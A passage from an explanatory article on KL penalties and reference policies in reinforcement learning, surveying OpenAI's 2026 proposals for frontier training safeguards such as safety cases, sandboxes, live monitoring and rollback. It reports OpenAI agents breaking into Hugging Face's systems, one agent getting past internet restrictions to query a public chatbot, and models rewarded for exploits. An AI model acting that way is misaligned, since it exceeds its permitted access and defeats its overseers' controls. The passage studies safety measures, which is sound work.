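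Developers who reset the reference to allow further learning can still keep a guarantee relative to the original policy, π₀. They would enforce a second KL budget against a frozen copy of π₀, alongside the penalty towards the latest reference. But this budget would bring back the limit on ability that the reset was meant to remove. Measuring the divergence from π₀ without limiting it would at least show how far the policy had moved, though an average over sampled replies can easily miss a rare change.

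### OpenAI's proposals for frontier training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safeguards for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company admits that this rigour is hard to achieve for AI models and presents its guidelines as a first version.

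The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practice and the investigation of incidents. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI wants developers to avoid rewarding exploits, clean up training data and graders, and stop automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. It also recommends stronger sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a model can reach) and live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, also lists stress tests, approval by senior leaders and the ability to roll a model back to an earlier version. He thinks the list is good but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

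Neither summary lists a KL penalty, a KL budget or closeness to a trusted policy among the safeguards. The nearest equivalent is the rollback, which returns to an earlier policy after something has gone wrong, whereas a KL constraint would limit the change beforehand. Cleaning up graders addresses the same problem as the fourth row of the programming table, in which cheating stops earning a reward. Sandboxes limit which actions can have an effect outside, however likely the policy is to take them, so they don't need a reference policy. They must have no gaps, however, and thezvi notes that one of OpenAI's agents had recently got past the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot.

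Another OpenAI document, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, has a similar emphasis. It describes three safeguards: monitoring, alignment and security. The alignment work includes better reward models and training models to be honest about their actions, but the document does not mention KL divergence or a reference policy. Monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computation that the monitored models use to generate output, so OpenAI is evidently willing to spend substantial computation on safety during training.

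In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explained that the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training because it is less certain of a model's alignment at that stage. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

A KL penalty may still be part of this training. Companies often treat it as a setting of the learning algorithm rather than a safeguard, and developers of the leading closed models generally do not publish such settings. OpenAI's August account does not give the training objective for GPT-6 Astra, so it leaves open whether the company used a KL penalty, how strong it was and which model was the reference.
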